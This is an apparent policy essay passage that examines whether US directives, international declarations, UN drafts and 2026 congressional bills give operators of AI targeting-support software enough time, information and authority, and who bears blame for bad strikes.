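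Targeting software may make these duties harder to meet. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, legal scholars Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo raise concerns about whether Israel's reported use of such systems complies with the rules on proportionality and on distinguishing civilians from fighters. But software can also make more precautions feasible. If a program can compare old and new satellite pictures of a building in a minute, an army that has the program would find it harder to justify skipping the comparison.

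### Directive 3000.09 and targeting software

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires training, controls that trained operators can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching functions off. These provisions cover some of the information and authority an operator needs, but the directive sets no minimum time for making a decision.

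According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never been clearly defined. American officials have defended the vagueness by saying that the right level differs between weapons and situations. That is reasonable, since a ship's defence against missiles and a planned strike on a building need different rules. But an officer with 20 seconds per target then can't cite the directive to show that she needs more time.

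Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the directive doesn't cover decision-support systems, because it governs weapons, not software that advises people on using them. They attribute the gap to a flawed assumption that such software preserves human judgement because it does not itself use force.

They are probably right about a program such as the Maven Smart System when it produces a target list. The boundary is less clear for software built into a weapon. The directive counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if it identifies possible targets and cues them to an operator, who selects which to engage. It therefore arguably applies if the captain's labels come from the armed drone's own software, but probably not if they come from a separate program at headquarters. That difference has little to do with how much she needs to check the labels.

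Rosen and Anderson-Samways would extend the directive to require careful human review of each AI-generated target at every stage of targeting. They would also require logs and readable records of the system's reasoning, and a legal review of the software as a "means or method of warfare". "Careful" review is a higher standard than approval, but it does not set a minimum time for the officer's review.

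### The January 2026 strategy

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy that called for adopting AI at "wartime speed". Advocates disagree about the strategy's effect on the directive. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (March 2026) reported that the strategy had "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate levels of human judgment. The Arms Control Association's article from that summer describes the requirement as already established in the directive.

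The later account is more likely to be correct. The *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation sent to Congress in June, also treats the directive as current policy. A defence bill in the House would order the Pentagon to update the directive, which would make little sense if it had lapsed. So the requirement seems to still be in force, but alongside a strategy that rewards speed.

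ARI points out in its letter that federal law does not clearly stop AI-enabled weapons from selecting and killing people without real human control. The Pentagon can rewrite its directive without a vote in Congress. A supplier's conditions are also unlikely to guarantee human control, because the government now requires AI companies to allow "any lawful use" of their products, according to Human Rights Watch.

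President Trump has promised that a person will always make lethal decisions (Good Morning America, 2026). That promise would be met even if an officer approved every recommendation within two seconds.

### The Political Declaration and the UN talks

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is the text that deals most directly with automation bias, but it is not legally binding. The United States launched it in 2023, and dozens of other states endorsed it. It calls for training so that people who use military AI or approve its use understand its limits, can make judgements suited to the context and can "mitigate the risk of automation bias". It covers military AI in general, including the captain's software.

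The declaration treats automation bias mainly as a training problem. Training may help, but flawed advice still misled the AI-trained physicians in the Pakistani trial. Even after training on automation bias, an officer with forty seconds and no second source may have no way to tell that the label is wrong.

A United Nations group of government experts has been negotiating rules on lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 2025 drafts call for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", supported by measures such as training and limits on the targets, area and duration of an attack. They describe an autonomous weapon as one that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without human intervention in those tasks. Software whose recommendations a person must approve falls outside that description, even if the person does little more than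 approve them.

A treaty based on those drafts could therefore regulate an autonomous drone closely without covering the captain's screen. Human Rights Watch supports a new treaty on autonomous weapons in its *Opening Statement to Oireachtas Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its briefing for separate UN discussions in June, *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), is broader, covering AI used in deciding whom to target, what force to use and how to weigh expected harm to civilians. The UN discussions were more relevant to the captain's problem, but they were informal exchanges between states, not treaty negotiations.

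### What Congress may require

American lawmakers proposed several sets of rules in 2026, and the annual defence act is the most likely way for them to become law. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the act (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The two chambers usually agree on a compromise in December or January, so the AI provisions may still change or be dropped.

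Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares the proposals. Section 1647 of the Senate version covers autonomous weapons and military AI used in targeting. It would require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility", including the ability to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system", and that they understand the context in which the weapon is operating. The Arms Control Association adds that systems would have to give operators adequate monitoring data and record how they selected targets.

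This wording suits autonomous weapons better than decision support. The captain's software uses no force, and she can stop the process by pressing reject, so she would easily meet the part about intervening even if she did not know whether the label was right. A separate requirement, that personnel learn to question and override AI outputs, would help her more.

Section 1524 of the House version would address the gap that Rosen and Anderson-Samways identified by extending Directive 3000.09 to AI intended to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force. It lists subjects for the new policy, including human responsibility, training and intervention, but leaves the details to the Pentagon.

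A third text is the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act), which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June 2026. It applies to systems that "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets", and would require them to give timely feedback on the quality and sufficiency of the data behind them. This provision is especially relevant to a reviewer, because an officer who learned that a building's entry was ten years old would know which recommendation to check. However, the bill covers only those systems that are themselves autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons, so a separate program that draws up target lists may escape it.

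Another bill, from Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs, would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). That would stop a defense secretary from dropping the standard by memo, but it would not by itself make the phrase's meaning clearer.

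Just Security concludes that none of the Senate's proposals settles how much time, information and independence an operator needs, or deals with the pace of AI-enabled operations. Few require reports on overreliance, it notes. If an officer approved a strike on a school because of an outdated record, a register of technical failures might not include the strike, since the software had worked as designed. The WARP Act, from Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton, comes closest to studying the problem. It would require the Pentagon to find out where AI improves or degrades its operators' performance.

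### The September hearing and a five-second minimum

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on military AI. The commission is a bipartisan House body that can draw attention to a problem but can't move a bill through Congress. Its hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), mentioned decision-support systems and the erosion of meaningful human control. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The five listed witnesses came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, and none was listed as representing the Pentagon.

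In a policy paper, ARI recommends a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt. ARI argues that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that their understanding improves until about seven. It considers five seconds necessary but not sufficient for oversight, and also recommends training, better displays and certification of the software before purchase.

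The evidence for the five-second figure comes partly from a laboratory study of how quickly drivers of automated cars grasp the traffic around them. Noticing where other cars are is much simpler than deciding whether a truck is a launcher or whether a strike would be lawful. Five seconds may be enough to notice that something is happening, but not to call anyone or open a second source.

The rule also wouldn't cover the approval of target lists, which causes the most concern, because it applies to autonomous engagement. Even if Congress extended it to those approvals, the 20 seconds reportedly spent approving each of Lavender's names would already be four times the minimum.

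ARI cites the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003 as evidence, but the rule probably wouldn't have prevented them. ARI writes that the operator had less than ten seconds in the Tornado case, but the British inquiry put the time at about a minute, far more than five seconds. A pause might have helped more in the F-18 case, where the officer didn't intend to fire when he did. But Patriot is a missile-defence system, so the exemption might well have covered both shootdowns.

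The texts differ in what they would give an operator whose job is to approve software's recommendations:

| Text | Covers decision-support software? | Minimum time | Information and power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 57 | Yes, whatever tools an army uses | None; "everything feasible" | Verify the target; cancel if it proves civilian |
| Directive 3000.09 | Probably not, unless part of a weapon | None | Training, clear controls, ability to switch off |
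| Political Declaration | Yes, but not binding | None | Training on limits and automation bias |
| UN drafts of 2025 | No | None | Training; limits on an attack's targets, area and duration |
| Senate section 1647 | Yes, if used in targeting | None | Monitoring data, records, ability to intervene |
| House section 1524 | Yes | Left to the Pentagon | Left to the Pentagon |
| HALO Act | Only if part of a weapon | None | Feedback on data quality, records, ability to stop |
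| ARI's proposal | No | Five seconds | Certification that states known weaknesses |

### The military case against fixed delays

Missile defence is the clearest case for exempting some decisions from a compulsory pause. Suppose a ship's gun can hit missiles only within 1.5 kilometres, and one is approaching at 300 metres a second. That leaves five seconds to fire, and a five-second pause would use all of them. Under Directive 3000.09, some human-supervised defences against sudden or overwhelming attacks are already exempt from its special senior review.

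Delay can also get troops killed when they are under fire. If a mortar lands a round near a patrol every five seconds, a two-minute review allows 24 more rounds, while a required five-second delay allows only one. The objection therefore applies mainly to the longer delays that a thorough check would need. But the troops often have evidence that the software lacks, because they may be able to see where the rounds are coming from. A quick approval based on their report can be better informed than a slow one based on an old database.

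The broadest argument against requiring human review is that a slower army loses. Military planners describe combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. ARI accepts that the side that completes the cycle faster has a structural advantage. Suppose software cuts the time needed to find and strike a mobile launcher from 60 minutes to 10. A three-minute review raises that to 13, which is still far faster than before, but a launcher that drives off after 12 minutes would escape. The review adds no delay if officers can complete it while an aircraft is on its way, which an army could often arrange.

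Jamming makes human approval harder to require, because a drone that has lost contact with its operator can't wait for it. ARI calls this the strongest operational argument for autonomy. The HALO Act would bar an unmanned weapon that has lost contact from attacking any target an operator hadn't already selected. That would protect against mistakes nobody could stop, but it would also make some drones useless when the enemy jams them.

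In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, an essay for the National Defense University, Annett (2026) opposes "fixed control points." She would have people approve individual decisions when escalation or legality is the main concern, and supervise without approving each one when speed matters more. People would remain accountable in both cases. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general quoted by Task & Purpose, likewise regards "appropriate human judgment" as the standard that matters, and distinguishes AI that supports an attack from AI that controls it.

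Annett's flexibility makes sense when an enemy sets the pace, but it is less convincing when the army does, because a commander could raise the number of targets and then use the faster pace to justify less human control. Deptula's distinction also means little in practice if officers have no time to check what the software recommends.

These objections are all weak when the targets are buildings that an army has kept on a list for years. A minimum review time for planned, fixed targets, with exemptions for missile defence and troops under fire, would avoid most of the military drawbacks. It might still reduce the number of strikes on the first day of a war, when surprise is most valuable, unless the army had done the reviews beforehand.

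### Who should bear the blame

Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where an operator takes the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as the crumpling front of a car protects the people inside. By this argument, the captain shouldn't bear the blame for a bad strike if she had no realistic way to detect the error or refuse. Punishing her would be unfair, and it could let the army keep the same software, deadline and database.

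Many argue that the law already places responsibility above the operator. According to Just Security, command responsibility, state responsibility and individual criminal responsibility apply whether or not an army uses AI, but AI may make them harder to enforce. When bad data, a wrong output and a hurried operator all contribute to a strike, investigators may struggle to show whose failure was decisive.

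Command responsibility generally makes commanders criminally liable when they knew or had reason to know of their subordinates' war crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. An officer who attacked a milk tanker because she honestly believed it was a launcher has usually made a mistake, not committed a crime, so her commander may have no crime to answer for. A state can still owe compensation for an unlawful strike even if no one is convicted, but that doesn't establish who should have acted differently.

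A commander can also be responsible for his own decisions. If he orders 20-second reviews knowing that one name in ten is wrong, he has helped to plan the attacks that follow, and Article 57 applies to him directly. This direct responsibility answers Elish's concern better than command responsibility does, because it doesn't depend on finding the operator guilty first. Someone still has to investigate the order as well as the officer who followed it.

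For each engagement or class of engagements, the HALO Act would require the Pentagon to name a "designated commander" who is accountable however much AI contributed. The bill defines this person as the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the system, which makes it harder to leave the blame with the captain. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want a named person for each engagement, but they would allow anyone in the chain of command. An army could therefore name the captain, which would create the problem Elish describes.

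Naming a senior officer doesn't improve the check on each target. A commander could not carefully judge 1,000 strikes in a day himself. The bill's reference to a "class of engagements" would let him approve a category instead, leaving the captain to judge a particular truck.

Excusing operators completely would remove one of their incentives to check. It seems fairer to hold an operator responsible for what she could have noticed and done in the time she had, and her superiors responsible for the deadline, the data and the consequences of refusing. The HALO Act would require records of target data, the system's logic and the operator's actions, which would help investigators separate her responsibility from theirs. Investigators would also need to know how long she had, which other sources she could open, and what had happened to officers who refused before her.
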